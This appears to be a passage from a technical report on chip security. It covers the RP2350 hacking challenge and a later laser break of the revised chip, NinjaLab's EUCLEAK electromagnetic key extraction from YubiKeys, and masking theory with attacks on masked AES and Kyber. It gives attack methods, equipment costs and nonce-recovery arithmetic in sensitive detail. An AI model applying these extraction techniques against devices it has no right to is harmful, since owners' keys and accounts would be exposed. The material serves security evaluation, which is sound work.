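According to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*, the company had two hardware security specialists, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, test the chip before launch. It then offered $10,000 to the first person to read a 128-bit secret from a locked RP2350 within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which required physical access. The company had promised one prize but paid all four in full, a total of $80,000. Roth's firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the defences, found a fifth attack.

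### Five ways in

Aedan Cullen, an independent engineer, attacked the power supply of the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Keysight, a company that tests chips against such attacks, reports in *Security Highlight* (2025) that Cullen examined the chip optically, read datasheets and patents, and worked out that this memory had its own power pin. To guard against power faults, the chip read a known value before its security flags, and that value should come out wrong if the power was bad. But a memory that has lost power may keep returning the last value it read. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read the known value correctly, so the chip read that value again in place of its flags.

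The bits in the known value happened to open the debugging port and start a second type of processor core, which secure boot does not support. This made the secret easy to read. Keeping eight copies of each flag did not help, because the fault replaced all of them with the same wrong value.

Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham attacked the chip by glitching its main supply voltage. One of the chip's restart modes runs a program already in memory without checking its signature, and only trusted software is supposed to request it. The code that received restart requests was protected against faults, but the code that carried them out was written as if the requests were already safe, and skipping one instruction there was enough to trigger the unchecked restart. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the glitch detectors missed the disturbance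 because they were calibrated for the chip's normal clock, while this code ran on a slower one. Muench called the challenge a "multi-month project" with many dead ends.

Kévin Courdesses used a laser, which the glitch detectors were not designed to detect. One fault made the chip check the signature on a genuine program and then run a different, unsigned one. The cryptography worked correctly. A proof-checking device could fail the same way by verifying a valid proof for a harmless DNA sequence and then making a dangerous one. Its designers would have to protect the link between the proof and the sequence it makes as carefully as the checker itself. Courdesses built the whole laser system, and *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) provides the manufacturing files.

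Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which can disturb one part of the chip without affecting the spots that the glitch detectors monitor. The start-up code calculates each memory lock twice and compares the results. Two well-timed faults defeated this check and left the secret unlocked. Hextree also found that side channels could reveal the coprocessor's random delays, which makes the delays a weaker defence.

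IOActive read the memory with an ion beam, as described earlier, which required neither fault injection nor a working chip. The team removed the wiring above the memory and scanned the exposed contacts with a weak ion beam, which deposits positive charge. Two neighbouring bits share each contact. If at least one of them is 1, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright, and if both are 0, the charge stays and the contact looks dark. That is enough to read a key stored next to blank memory. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips.

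Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

Cullen's attack scores roughly 21 points on ENISA's scale, well below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. This assumes that finding the attack took more than four months (6 points), an expert (5) and specialised equipment (3), and that repeating it would take up to a day (3), a proficient person (2) and standard equipment (2). These assumptions are generous to the chip, since the whole challenge lasted under five months and Keysight puts the equipment at well under $1,000.

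### The corrected chip

Within a year of launch, Raspberry Pi released a corrected version, the A4. The company changed the circuitry around the one-time-programmable memory to stop Cullen's attack, and rewrote parts of the start-up program to stop those of Muench, Courdesses and Hextree. That program is built into the chip's wiring, so a software update cannot replace it. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold stock from distributors, but chips already in products kept the flaws. Owners can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks on those chips by turning off certain features, such as updates over USB, but Raspberry Pi had no remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's.

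The A4 did not fix the weakness that IOActive found. Raspberry Pi recommends storing each bit as a pair, either 01 or 10. Both look the same under the ion beam because each contains a single 1. In case attackers learn to read the two bits in a pair separately, it also recommends storing a larger block of data and hashing it to get the key, so that they would have to read the whole block.

In September 2026 Ledger Donjon broke the A4 with a laser. Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker with a commercial interest in how people judge chips that rival wallets might use. According to Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026), the attack requires physical access, destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

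The attack exploited an exception to the rule that closes the debugging port. The permanent flag has eight copies, but trusted software can override it by setting bits in an ordinary register, a small store inside the chip. Setting two of those bits was enough to reopen the port with full access. Plin writes that storing a policy in a way that resists faults does not guarantee that its enforcement will resist them too.

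Finding the two bits was the hard part. Plin ran a program that repeatedly changed selected bits of the register, which kept their transistors emitting light, while an infrared camera took long exposures. Plin then repeated this with different bits. Subtracting one set of images from the other removed most of the glow from the rest of the chip and left faint spots connected with the register. Each comparison took about 11 hours of exposure, and Plin made five. The images narrowed the search so much that the successful laser scan covered only 0.006% of the chip's logic area.

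Pulses at two neighbouring spots then set the bits, even though the glitch detectors were at their highest sensitivity. Plin restarted the chip in a recovery mode that stops before the owner's software can lock the secret, and read the secret through the debugging port. But Plin tested only one chip, and had practised on it before locking it. An attacker with a stolen device would have to practise on another chip and then find the same spots on the target. That should be possible, since the two chips have the same layout, but Plin did not demonstrate it.

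### Did the fixes raise the price?

| Attack | Method | Equipment | Effect of the A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | Supply glitch | Well under $1,000 | Fixed |
| Muench | Supply glitch | Relatively inexpensive | Fixed |
| Courdesses | Laser | Under €1,000, home-built | Fixed |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Typically $4,000 to over $10,000 | Fixed |
| IOActive | Ion beam imaging | $400–600 an hour with an operator | Not fixed; owners can store keys differently |
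| Ledger Donjon | Light imaging and laser | About $250,000 | Found on the A4 |

The fixes most hindered anyone who wanted to attack many devices. Keysight warned that someone could build the two supply glitches into a modchip, an add-on circuit that injects the fault automatically and typically costs under $100. Both published attacks that work on the A4 require opening the chip, so a modchip could not carry them out.

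The price rose less for an attacker who wants a single key. IOActive's method still works if the owner has stored the key in the ordinary way, and a day or two of rented time costs thousands of dollars. Donjon's method might also be possible for less than $250,000, which is the price of the laboratory's equipment. Later attackers can start from the published findings, which may spare them much of the imaging. Cheap lasers are also spreading. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* describes a $500 design whose makers, Beaumont and Trowell, say that clients dismiss laser attacks as too expensive to worry about. However, a cheap laser might not be precise enough. In Plin's tests, the spots where a pulse cleared bits were far more widespread than the spots where it set them, and a pulse often cleared the entire register.

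There may also be cheaper attacks on the A4 that nobody has published. Raspberry Pi's second prize, another $20,000, was for a side-channel attack on its encryption code, so it gave people little reason to look for new glitches.

Cullen and Plin both got in through the debugging port, which the chip's owner had permanently closed. Cullen corrupted the flag as the chip read it. After Raspberry Pi protected that step, Plin instead changed the register that overrides the flag.

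## EUCLEAK: keys read from a certified secure element by its electromagnetic emissions

A YubiKey is a small USB device that people plug in to prove who they are when they sign in to an online account. The YubiKey 5 keeps its private keys in a secure element, the SLE78, made by the German company Infineon, which had an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, unlike the RP2350. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a security company in Montpellier, extracted a key from a YubiKey by holding a coil half a millimetre wide above the chip while it signed messages. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) traces the leak to one step of the signature calculation, whose timing depended on a secret number.

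### Why emissions depend on data

A logic gate draws most of its current when its output changes, because it has to charge or discharge the wire it drives. A chip therefore draws more current when eight wires go from 00000000 to 11111111 than when they go to 00000001, which changes only one wire. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a small voltage in any loop of wire nearby, so an attacker with a coil can follow the chip's activity without touching the circuit. A recording of this voltage also shows how long each step takes, which can reveal information about the values being processed if the program does extra work for some of them.

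In simple analysis, the attacker reads the secret from the shape of one trace. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind on Android phones, in which the attacker could see the order of two operations and tell from it how many zeros a secret number ended in. Statistical analysis, such as the byte-by-byte attack on AES described earlier, combines many traces to find differences much smaller than the noise.

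Suppose a chip draws 1 unit more current when a secret bit is 1 than when it is 0, and random noise typically shifts each measurement, or trace, by 10 units. One trace reveals almost nothing about the bit. Averaging *N* traces divides the noise by √*N*, so 100 traces reduce it to 1 unit, still as large as the difference between the two levels. With 1,600 traces it falls to a quarter of a unit, and an attacker who knows the two possible levels will get the bit right about 98% of the time. If the designer doubles the noise, the attacker needs 6,400 traces, four times as many, for the same accuracy.

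Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies many of these chips. BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance* recommends masking, which splits secrets into random shares, and constant-time code, which takes the same time whatever the data. BSI accepts that some leakage may remain if exploiting it is impractical.

Averaging traces works only if the secret stays the same across them. The number Roche wanted was different for every signature, so he had to recover it from a single trace.

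### The number that gives away the key

When someone registers a YubiKey with a website, the device creates a private key and sends the site the matching public key. At each sign-in, the site sends a new challenge, which the YubiKey signs. This protocol, called FIDO, normally uses the ECDSA signature scheme.

Let *d* be the private key, *h* the hash of the message and *n* a large public prime. For each signature the device picks a new random number *k*, called the nonce, and uses an elliptic curve to compute a number *r* from it. Computing *r* from *k* is easy, but at real sizes nobody knows a practical way to go back. The device then computes

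*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

and sends out *r* and *s* as the signature. An observer knows everything in this equation except *d* and *k*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange it to get the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

For example, the device might use a tiny curve with *n* = 19 and a private key *d* = 5 to sign a message with hash *h* = 4. It picks *k* = 8, which gives *r* = 13 on this curve. Dividing by 8 modulo 19 is the same as multiplying by 12, because 8 × 12 = 96, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 19. So *s* = 12 × (4 + 13 × 5) = 828, which is 11 modulo 19, and the signature is (13, 11).

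An attacker who learns that *k* was 8 computes 11 × 8 − 4 = 84, then divides by 13 modulo 19. This means multiplying by 3, because 13 × 3 = 39 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 19. The result is 84 × 3 = 252, which leaves remainder 5, so the private key is 5.

According to *Sleep Reveals the Nonce*, any reuse, bias or partial knowledge of nonces is enough to recover the key. A few bits of the nonce *k* from each of several signatures can suffice, so designers have to protect every step that handles *k*.

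### Learning the code from a different card

One such step is finding *k*⁻¹. Infineon's code used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides *n* by *k*, then *k* by the remainder, and continues until nothing is left over. In the small example it goes:

19 = 2 × 8 + 3
8 = 2 × 3 + 2
3 = 1 × 2 + 1
2 = 2 × 1 + 0

The quotients 2, 2, 1 and 2 are enough to reconstruct the nonce, because

2 + 1/(2 + 1/(1 + 1/2)) = 19/8.

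With a real key, roughly the first half of the quotients would do, since the attacker already knows *n*.

Each round of division on Infineon's chip took longer the more binary digits the first number had than the second, so its duration indicated that difference rather than the quotient itself. In the example, 19 has five binary digits, 8 has four, 3 and 2 have two each and 1 has one, so the differences are 1, 2, 0 and 1. Of the eighteen possible nonces, only 8 gives that pattern.

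Roche had no access to Infineon's source code and couldn't check a theory on a YubiKey, because it doesn't let anyone choose or see its private keys. Roche instead used a Feitian A22, a cheap smart card with a similar Infineon chip. It is an open Java Card, which anyone can write programs for. Roche loaded known private keys onto it and could then calculate the nonce behind every signature.

The first 1,000 traces took about seven hours to record. The number of division rounds was always close to what the known nonce should produce, but never exactly the same. Roche suspected that the chip was disguising the nonce. The card could also verify signatures, which involves the same kind of inversion on a public number. Infineon had not disguised that calculation, and its number of rounds matched the expected number every time.

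The chip disguised the nonce *k* by multiplying it by a random number *m*. It inverted *mk* instead of *k*, then multiplied the result by *m* to get *k*⁻¹. If *m* is as long as the nonce, an attacker who learns *mk* learns nothing about *k*. Roche guessed that Infineon might have used a shorter multiplier to save time, and tested every value of up to 32 bits against ten traces. Exactly one value fitted in eight of the traces, and finer timing details identified the multiplier in the other two. The multiplier was always an odd 32-bit number, so a computer could search all of its roughly two billion possible values.

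Roche still had to recover *mk* from the timing. The attack program guesses the first few binary digits, works out what timing they would cause in the early rounds, and discards guesses that don't fit. It then adds a few digits to the remaining guesses and repeats the process. The digit differences alone gave too little information at full size, and Roche gave up in the summer of 2023. Early in 2024 Roche returned to the problem and worked out how the chip carried out each division. This revealed more leaks, including the number of steps in each division, and the attack succeeded with them on the Feitian card in March.

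### The attack on the YubiKey

Two weeks later the attack worked on a YubiKey 5Ci whose private key Roche did not know. After opening the plastic case and placing the coil above the chip, Roche recorded the emissions from 200 signatures in about five minutes. Six of the traces had rounds that were easy to interpret. Roche compared these with 179 reference patterns from the Feitian card, which worked even though the YubiKey had a different version of Infineon's library. Roche recovered the nonces from five of the six traces, and any one of those nonces was enough to compute the private key. The sixth failed because Roche had misread two rounds.

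The equipment, which fits in a backpack, cost about €10,000, including the computer. A better oscilloscope used on the YubiKey added about €30,000, but Roche is confident that the cheaper one would have worked. The analysis took about 24 hours, nearly all spent matching patterns by hand, and Roche expects that automation would cut it to less than an hour.

Roche estimates that an attacker would need the device for under an hour. This assumes a reliable way to open and reclose the case. Roche did not develop one, and a colleague had destroyed some models while opening them. The attack on the secret key is proven, but nobody has shown that a thief could return the YubiKey without its owner noticing.

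The attacker must also get the YubiKey to sign something, which can require the victim's username and password, and sometimes a PIN. Each website has its own private key on the device, so the attacker must make a separate recording for every account. The clone works until the owner cancels the registration. Websites can limit the damage by checking a counter that the device increases with each use. Once the clone has signed in, the real YubiKey will send a number that the site has already seen, and the site can lock the account.

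### Fourteen years of certificates

Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years. In that time, Infineon chips with the vulnerable library went through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. Evaluators can see the source code, which gave them a great advantage over Roche.

There were fewer than 80 independent checks, because the same laboratory, TÜViT, performed all the evaluations, and many covered successive versions of the same products. A mistake or assumption in one evaluation could easily carry over to the next. Makers of passports and other products also rely on the chip's certificate when they have their own software certified, so they may never examine the library themselves.

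By the scoring rules given earlier, EUCLEAK scores roughly 25 points, six short of what AVA_VAN.5 requires. Finding the attack took more than four months (6 points), an expert (5) and specialised equipment (3). Roche used the Feitian card as a chip with known secrets, but the card was on open sale, so it adds no points. Repeating the attack would take about a day (3), an expert (4) and the same equipment (4).

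### Who was affected, and what the makers did

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists as affected the YubiKey 5 and Security Key series with firmware older than 5.7, and the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module, with firmware older than 2.4.0. To extract a signing key from the YubiHSM 2, an attacker also needs a credential with permission to use that key. Keys for RSA and for Ed25519, another signature scheme, are not affected. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) lists the company's iShield Key 1 as affected too.

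Roche found the same timing leak in Infineon's Optiga Trust M, a security chip for connected devices. On an Infineon TPM, Roche saw the expected number of division rounds but did not extract a key. Infineon would neither confirm nor deny that the TPM was vulnerable, but heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI later recertified three Infineon TPMs after firmware updates fixed the flaw in them.

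Other products used Infineon's chips without its library. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI said German identity cards and passports were among them, so the attack does not work on them. Passports from some other countries may be vulnerable because several developers of passport software use the library, but Roche did not test any. STMicroelectronics, a competitor, says its certified products use a constant-time method and are unaffected. In November 2024 the German security consultancy Secorvo (2024) found that most makers of possibly affected products had said nothing.

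Infineon fixed the flaw by making the multiplier as long as the nonce, and told Roche in July 2024, three months after hearing of the attack, that the patch worked. Roche declined its offer of a patched TPM for testing, because the change would be hard to confirm without the source code. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a talk given that March, lists corrected libraries for Infineon's newer chips but none for the 90-nanometre family used in the YubiKey 5, and notes that Infineon had made no public statement. The company had been more open about ROCA, an earlier flaw in how its library generated RSA keys, which it explained publicly in *Information on software update of RSA key generation function*.

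Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche got in touch, and began shipping the new firmware in May 2024. Yubico considers firmware updates a security risk and does not allow them on YubiKeys, so the keys it had already sold remain vulnerable. It rated the problem moderate, 4.9 out of 10, and did not set up a replacement programme. It advises owners to keep hold of their keys and to deregister any they lose.

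That is sensible advice for most people. Security keys mainly protect against phishing, in which a remote criminal tricks people into giving away their passwords, and EUCLEAK doesn't help a remote criminal. Both Yubico and NinjaLab say that using an affected key is safer than using none. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) records no exploitation, but its entry dates from the day Roche published, so it is weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

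The advice works less well when the attacker is the person holding the device. Yubico acknowledges that someone who recovers a YubiKey's attestation key could build a fake YubiKey that websites accept as genuine. A company holding a proof-checking device could impersonate it in the same way, and wouldn't need to steal the device or hide the damage to its case.

Software licences give the holder a similar motive. CERT@VDE's *Phoenix Contact* (2025) warns that an attacker who breaks a USB licence dongle containing the flawed library could create unlimited licences that look legitimate. The maker could at least fix those dongles with a firmware update.

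### Repeating the attack

EUCLEAK was NinjaLab's second attack on a security key. In 2021 the company cloned Google's Titan key by recording emissions from its NXP secure element. As with the YubiKey, the researchers first practised on a device whose keys they knew. The Titan attack took about ten hours with the key, then six hours of analysis. In a later talk, Roche said the NXP chip was already old and had last been certified in 2015.

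In his blog post *Cloning Google Titan 2FA keys*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes a news report that put the equipment at up to $12,000 and concluded that only a state would attempt the attack. Schneier disagrees, and his objection is fair, since many criminals and companies could afford the equipment, though fewer could find someone able to use it.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group tried to repeat EUCLEAK in two weeks in late 2024. Commercial probes would not have arrived in time, so the team made a probe by winding thin coaxial cable into a half-millimetre loop and shielding it with copper tube from a discarded heating part. A YubiKey-like device signs only after someone touches it, so they wired up a relay to simulate the touch. They later found a factory test input that would have done this more easily. Their amplifiers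 interfered with one another, and they had to build a separate timer because of a fault in the oscilloscope's firmware.

| | Titan (2021) | EUCLEAK (2024) | NCC Group (late 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the device | About 10 hours | 5 minutes of recording; under an hour estimated in all | Up to two weeks, including building the equipment |
| Analysis | About 6 hours | About 24 hours | Not completed |
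| Equipment | Up to $12,000 | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope | Home-made probe, laboratory oscilloscope |
| Result | Key cloned | Private key recovered | Signal captured, no key |

Kondziela introduces the project as a successful replication, but the team only captured the signal. They could see the features that leak the nonce, but ran out of time to record them more clearly and process them. Their improvised equipment, not Infineon's defences, caused nearly all the delays, so a team with commercial probes and another few weeks would probably have recovered a key. Still, two weeks was not enough for professionals to repeat an attack that had been published with a detailed explanation. If repeating EUCLEAK takes up to a month instead of a day, its score rises from 25 to 28, which is still below the 31 that the chip's certificate implied.

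## Masking: what a proof of side-channel security guarantees, and how masked chips have fared

Infineon hid the YubiKey's nonce by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to protect it. Masking also uses random numbers to hide secrets, but does so at every step of a calculation. Mathematicians have proved theorems about how much an attacker has to measure to undo it.

To mask a secret bit with *d* + 1 shares, a chip picks random bits for *d* of them and sets the last so that the XOR of all the shares equals the secret. (The XOR of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.) Any *d* of the shares are just random bits, so an attacker needs all *d* + 1. The chip picks new random bits for every run and must do the whole calculation without putting the shares back together.

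### A masked AND

XOR and inversion are easy to mask. To XOR two masked bits, the chip XORs their matching shares, and to invert a masked bit, it inverts one share. A cipher also needs AND, which is harder because the chip has to AND every share of one bit with every share of the other. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner showed how to do this safely in *Private Circuits* (2003).

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1. The chip splits *a* into *a*₁ = 0 and *a*₂ = 1, and *b* into *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 0. AND works like multiplication, so

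*ab* = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂.

The chip picks a new random bit *z*, say 1, and computes two output shares:

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *z* = 0 ⊕ 1 = 1
*c*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ ((*z* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁) = 0 ⊕ ((1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 1) = 0.

Their XOR is 1, which is the right answer, and no single wire reveals anything about *a* or *b*.

The brackets matter, even though the chip would get the same answer if it computed *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ first and added *z* afterwards. In that order, one wire would carry a value that is always 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and is 0 only half the time otherwise. An attacker with one needle on that wire who saw twenty zeros in twenty runs could be almost certain that both secrets were 0.

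With *d* + 1 shares, each AND becomes (*d* + 1)² ANDs and 2*d*(*d* + 1) XORs, and uses *d*(*d* + 1)/2 random bits. Two shares need 4 ANDs, 4 XORs and one random bit, while six shares need 36 ANDs, 60 XORs and 15 random bits. All three counts grow roughly with the square of the number of shares.

Ishai and colleagues proved that such a circuit is secure in the probing model, where an attacker can read any *t* wires during a clock cycle and switch to other wires between cycles. Their proof uses a simulator that produces readings with exactly the same statistics as the attacker's without using the secret, so the attacker's readings cannot reveal it. The main proof needs 2*t* + 1 shares, and a variant described in a footnote needs *t* + 1.

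The theorem is appealing because the designer has to predict only how much a chip will leak, not how. Ishai and colleagues were worried about undiscovered side channels, which a shield or filter built for known ones might not stop.

### From needles to noise

A coil above a chip picks up a little from every wire at once, including all the shares, so it breaks the limit of *t* wires. Noise in each reading protects the chip instead. In the noisy-leakage model that Prouff and Rivain used in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks* (2013), every small step of the calculation gives the attacker a noisy view of the values it uses. They proved that the information an attacker gets from a whole encryption shrinks exponentially as the number of shares grows. However, their proof needs a component that replaces old shares with new ones without leaking anything, and it only covers attackers who see encryptions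 of random messages.

*Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) removed both restrictions by connecting the two models. It replaces each noisy reading with an all-or-nothing one, which gives the attacker the exact value with some small probability and otherwise gives nothing. Anyone with the all-or-nothing readings could use them to generate readings that look just like the noisy ones, so the noisy readings cannot be more useful to an attacker. If the probability is low enough, the attacker hardly ever learns more than *t* of the values, and the theorem about needles applies.

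The guarantee holds for real noise, but it requires too many shares and too little leakage to be practical. *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* (Duc, Faust and Standaert, 2015) restates it for a circuit of *G* operations with *s* shares. The attacker's chance of success is at most *G* × e^(−*s*/12), provided that each share leaks little enough. For a circuit of 1,000 operations on bytes, guaranteeing a chance below one in a million takes about 250 shares, each leaking less than a trillionth of a bit.

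Duc, Faust and Standaert think most of this comes from the method of proof. They conjecture that if each share leaks *I* bits of information per trace, an attack needs about *c*/*I*ˢ traces, where *c* is a small constant. Their simulated attacks fit the conjecture well when there was enough noise. Masure and Standaert (2023), in *Prouff and Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, proved a bound much closer to the conjecture. It gives designers useful numbers, which the theorem with realistic assumptions does not, but to prove it they had to bring back the leak-free component. They themselves call that assumption unrealistic, and no chip satisfies it.

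### When extra shares help

In the earlier example of averaging traces, a chip drew 1 unit more current when a secret bit was 1, the noise was 10 units, and an attacker needed 1,600 traces to be right 98% of the time. Now suppose the chip splits the bit into two shares, which leak separately in the same way.

The attacker subtracts the average from each of the two readings and multiplies the results. If the secret is 0, the shares are equal, so both readings tend to be half a unit above average or both half a unit below, and the product averages +0.25. If the secret is 1, the shares differ and the product averages −0.25. The gap between the two cases has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, while the noise has grown from 10 to about 100. The attacker therefore needs 400 times as many traces, and each further share multiplies that number by 400.

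If the noise is a quarter of a unit, the attacker can read each share correctly 98% of the time from a single trace. With six shares, the XOR of the six readings is right 88% of the time, and a majority vote over five traces raises that to 98%.

| Shares | Traces needed, noise of 10 units | Traces needed, noise of ¼ unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 2 | 640,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 256 million | 3 |
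| 6 | 16 quadrillion | 5 |

Roche recorded 200 YubiKey signatures in five minutes. At that rate, 640,000 traces would take 11 days and 256 million would take 12 years. The same extra circuitry adds almost no protection on the low-noise chip.

Duc, Faust and Standaert found in simulations that the exponential growth begins when the signal-to-noise ratio falls below about 0.1. This ratio is the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. In the example, it is 0.0025 for the noisy chip and 4 for the quiet one.

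### Shares that meet by accident

The theorems also assume that each share leaks on its own, and ordinary circuits break this assumption in at least two ways.

One is the glitch, a brief wrong value at a gate's output. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may change several times in a clock cycle before it settles. (Attackers also use "glitch" to mean a deliberate voltage dip.) In the masked AND, if *z* arrives late on a wire that was at 0, the next gate briefly carries *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁, the value that the brackets were supposed to prevent.

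The secret can also leak through a transition, when one stored value replaces another. If a processor overwrites one of two shares with the other in the same register, the number of bits that flip depends on the XOR of the two, which is the secret. Programmers can avoid this by clearing the register in between, but processors also do things that programmers don't see. *A tale of resilience* tested masked AES programs on two common microcontrollers and found that the processors' parallel handling of data allowed successful attacks, even on programs that resisted leakage from transitions.

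Such flaws matter most on noisy chips, where masking should work best. Duc, Faust and Standaert simulated a two-share design in which a small part of the leakage depended on both shares together. As they added noise, the flaw became the attacker's best source of information, until extra noise slowed the attack only as much as it would have on an unmasked chip.

In 2006, Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen proposed threshold implementations to counter leakage from glitches. The designer divides the logic into blocks, each of which lacks one share of every input. With three shares, for example, one block computes *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₃ ⊕ *a*₃*b*₂. It never receives *a*₁ or *b*₁, so no glitch inside it can combine all three shares of either input. Registers between the stages stop glitches from spreading.

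Faust and colleagues published the robust probing model in 2018 to account for glitches. It assumes that an attacker who probes a wire learns every value that has flowed towards it since the last register, because a glitch might carry any of them. The model can also include transitions, as well as interference between neighbouring wires.

Checking a design against these models by hand is impractical, since a circuit with 10,000 wires has about 50 million pairs of wires and 167 billion sets of three. Several programs automate the check. maskVerif rearranges the formulas for each set of wires to show that they do not depend on the secret. It can deal with many sets at once, but it sometimes rejects a circuit that is safe. SILVER avoids these false alarms by computing the exact probabilities, but this limits it to small circuits. PROLEAD simulates the circuit on random inputs and looks for statistical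 differences. It can handle whole ciphers, but it provides only statistical evidence that they are secure, not a proof.

All three programs check a description of the circuit, so someone still has to measure the finished chip. Laboratories often compare traces recorded while the chip processes a fixed input with traces recorded for random inputs. According to the 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, Standaert has shown that this test cannot reliably detect the leakage that remains in masked implementations. A masked chip that passes the test can therefore still leak its key.

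### How masked chips have fared

Most published attacks on masked designs target software running on small general-purpose processors, which have turned out to add very little noise to an attacker's measurements. In *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms* (2021), Bronchain and Standaert attacked AES with six shares on an ARM Cortex-M0, a cheap processor core. They needed fewer than ten traces and a search through 2³² possible keys, which a computer can manage. On the slightly noisier Cortex-M3, AES with five shares took 1,000 traces and a search through 2⁴⁴ keys. They used a current probe, a small oscilloscope and off-the-shelf boards with some components removed.

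Adding shares also gave Bronchain and Standaert more measurements to use. In a masked AND with six shares, the chip uses each share of *a* six times, once with every share of *b*. They combined these measurements with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between related values. They calculate that the Cortex-M3 would need 14 shares to withstand an attack with a billion traces. By the formulas above, each AND would then become 196 ANDs and 364 XORs.

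Bronchain and Standaert considered a strong attacker who had practised on a device whose random numbers were known, which is hard to arrange with a finished product. They argue that evaluators should start from the worst case anyway, because any judgement of which attacks are practical soon goes out of date.

Machine learning has made some of this work easier. Gohr, Jacob and Schindler combined it with classical methods in a 2018 contest to break masked AES, and needed two to five traces for the harder of the two challenges (*CHES 2018 Side Channel Contest CTF*, 2019). A neural network trained on traces with known answers can find where the chip handles each share and learn how to combine them, so the attacker doesn't have to work this out. The survey also describes a method by Timon that needs neither a practice device nor any knowledge of how the masking works.

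Kyber, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key that should resist quantum computers, has been a popular recent target. The US has standardised it as ML-KEM. In *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner attacked a step of Kyber masked with up to six shares. They trained neural networks on 30,000 traces from the target device, which is possible because anyone can encrypt a message with the device's public key and ask the device to decrypt it. Training from scratch rarely worked for five and six shares, so they copied part of a network that had succeeded with one share fewer and extended it to cover the new share.

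Using four traces per message, Dubrova and colleagues recovered 79% of messages with two shares, 69% with three, 40% with four, 2.6% with five and 0.56% with six. Repeating each measurement five times and taking a majority vote raised the six-share figure to 87%. The chip picks new shares for every run, so the errors were probably independent and the vote removed most of them. Each recovered message gives the attacker the key for one session, and a set of specially chosen messages gives the long-term key. However, the researchers wrote the versions with more than two shares themselves, and only for the step they attacked.

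Masking with two shares protected Kyber768 less than the theory might lead a designer to hope. In *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768*, Ledger's laboratory, the Donjon, multiplied pairs of readings, as in the example above, and found one secret coefficient in about 200 traces, compared with 40 for an unmasked version. The 200 traces don't include the 100,000 runs the laboratory recorded in preparation to find the right moments in the trace.

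Full masking is slow, so some designers mask only part of a calculation. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) examines this for the layered calculation that Kyber uses to multiply polynomials. Masking one layer multiplied the number of traces an attacker needs by up to about ten, and masking three layers multiplied it by about a hundred. These gains are useful but fixed, unlike the exponential growth that the theorems guarantee.

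Dedicated hardware does not automatically do better than software, even though its designers' control over the noise should help. Ranney, Makaram and colleagues showed this in June 2026 in *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*. They studied the step in which ML-KEM re-encrypts a decrypted message and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. An attacker sends slightly altered ciphertexts and uses the power trace to tell whether the two ciphertexts being compared differ in only one or two bits or in about half of them. Each answer narrows down the key, and about 6,000 correct answers determine it.

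Ranney and colleagues first tested an unprotected version on a programmable chip. When it compared 32 bits at a time, they could tell the two cases apart only 63% of the time, too seldom to get the key. The figure rose to 99% at 128 bits and 100% at 512, because a mismatch changes more wires at once when more bits are compared. They then tested a masked version. Its parallel processing, which designers use for speed, leaked enough for them to recover the full key without combining readings from different moments. Their board was made for power analysis and has a built-in amplifier, so a real product would be harder to measure.

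There is much less public evidence about masked hardware designed to resist glitches. NinjaLab's *CHES 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023) invited attacks on one such design, an open-source AES circuit called SMAesH. *The SMAesH dataset*, which provides traces of that circuit, lists only two earlier public trace collections from protected hardware, neither widely used. The many breaks of masked software are weak evidence of how well a carefully designed secure element would resist attack.

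### Changing the key instead

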